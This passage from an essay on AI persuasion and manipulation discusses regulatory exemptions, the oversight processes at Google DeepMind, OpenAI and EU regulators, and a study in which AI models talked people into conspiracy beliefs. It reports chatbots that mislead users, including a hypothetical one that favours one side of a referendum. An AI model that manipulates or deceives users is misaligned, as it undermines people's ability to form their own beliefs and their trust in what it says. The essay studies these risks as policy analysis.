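| Grok brings up "white genocide" | Probably missed, because it is unclear that anyone acted on it |

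The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. This protects a lot of harmless laboratory work, but the Zurich team could argue that the exemption also covers its system. Its members would then escape the disclosure duty, even though an ethics committee whose advice wasn't binding had already failed to restrain them.

### Who decides and who finds out

The earlier failures also raise questions about who had the power to prevent them. The answers today vary by company and regulator.

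| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | EU regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review of manipulation? | A new frontier model, or a large gain in capability | Signs of misuse after release | A complaint, an incident or their own enquiries |
| Who is independent? | Outside testers and an ethics committee | Outside experts, if the company consults them | The regulators themselves |
| Who can stop a release? | A body inside the company | The company's leadership | Regulators, usually after release |
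| Who finds out afterwards? | Readers of its reports, and governments in serious cases | Readers of its reports | Whoever the regulator informs |

An ethics committee of outside academics approved Google DeepMind's manipulation study, so the 610 participants had independent people looking after their interests. But the committee doesn't decide whether to release the model to the public, and the millions of people who later use it depend on the company's own judgement, much as Facebook's users did in 2012.

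An outside body with the power to delay a release would be a big improvement, but only if it saw the right evidence. A panel that saw the GPT-4o update's good A/B results but not the expert testers' doubts might well have approved it.

None of these arrangements clearly requires a company to tell affected users what happened, as researchers do when they debrief participants. If a company finds that its chatbot favoured one side of a referendum for three months, it should tell every user who discussed the referendum with the chatbot and explain what the chatbot left out.

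There is some evidence that this would work. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that argued for a theory made people believe it more, but a later correction reversed the effect. Participants also trusted AI more after talking to a model that promoted a conspiracy theory than after talking to one that argued against it, so a company can't count on users to complain about being misled.

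### The case against stricter rules

Strict rules against persuasion could also block useful arguments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. But a test that only counts changed minds would count both the same way.

In the conspiracy experiment, the same models could talk people out of a false belief or into one, and Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth in the average change in belief. A limit on persuasiveness would therefore weaken a chatbot that corrects vaccine myths as well as one that spreads them. A government could also use such a limit against arguments it dislikes.

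Rules about honesty are more promising. When the researchers told a model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A chatbot can still mislead people by selecting true facts, and somebody has to decide what is accurate. But honesty rules target the harmful cases without penalizing a model for arguing well.

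The other objection is that the danger may be small. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI can be more persuasive than experts in studies but argues that there is no evidence of this in the real world. Tadepalli's reasoning is that if the technology were that powerful, campaigns and intelligence agencies should already be getting visible results from it. The eight-week study also found a very small effect in everyday use.

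That is a good argument against treating every persuasive chatbot as an emergency, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing is happening. An ordinary opinion poll, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, would be unlikely to detect a half-point shift, and nobody would know that a chatbot had caused it. Campaigns that work quietly are also the least likely to appear in a newspaper.

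Measuring the effects of popular chatbots would help settle this disagreement without restricting anyone's speech. If large studies kept finding no drift in users' opinions, regulators could leave persuasion alone and concentrate on deception. The companies are now in the best position to run such studies, but they have little reason to look for a result that would embarrass them.
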